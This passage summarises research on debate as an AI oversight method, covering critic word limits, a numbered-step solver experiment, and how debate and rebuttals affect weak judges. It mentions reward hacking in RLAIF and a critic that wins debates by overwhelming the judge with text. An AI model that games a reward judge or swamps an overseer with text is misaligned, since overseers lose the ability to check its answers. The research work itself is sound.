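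Kenton and colleagues also limited the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that this matters less than it seems, because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. But they worry that such a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error. A judge would most need a dispute broken into smaller parts when the error is subtle.

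In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues made the solver write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than before and fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. This is weak evidence against factored cognition, because the solver was numbering the steps of a solution rather than answering subquestions separately. But it suggests that a visible list of steps won't protect a judge by itself.

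Extra rounds of debate have had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on code and logic problems without training them to debate. Debate improved judgments in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with their usual judge, but it helped when they stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words.
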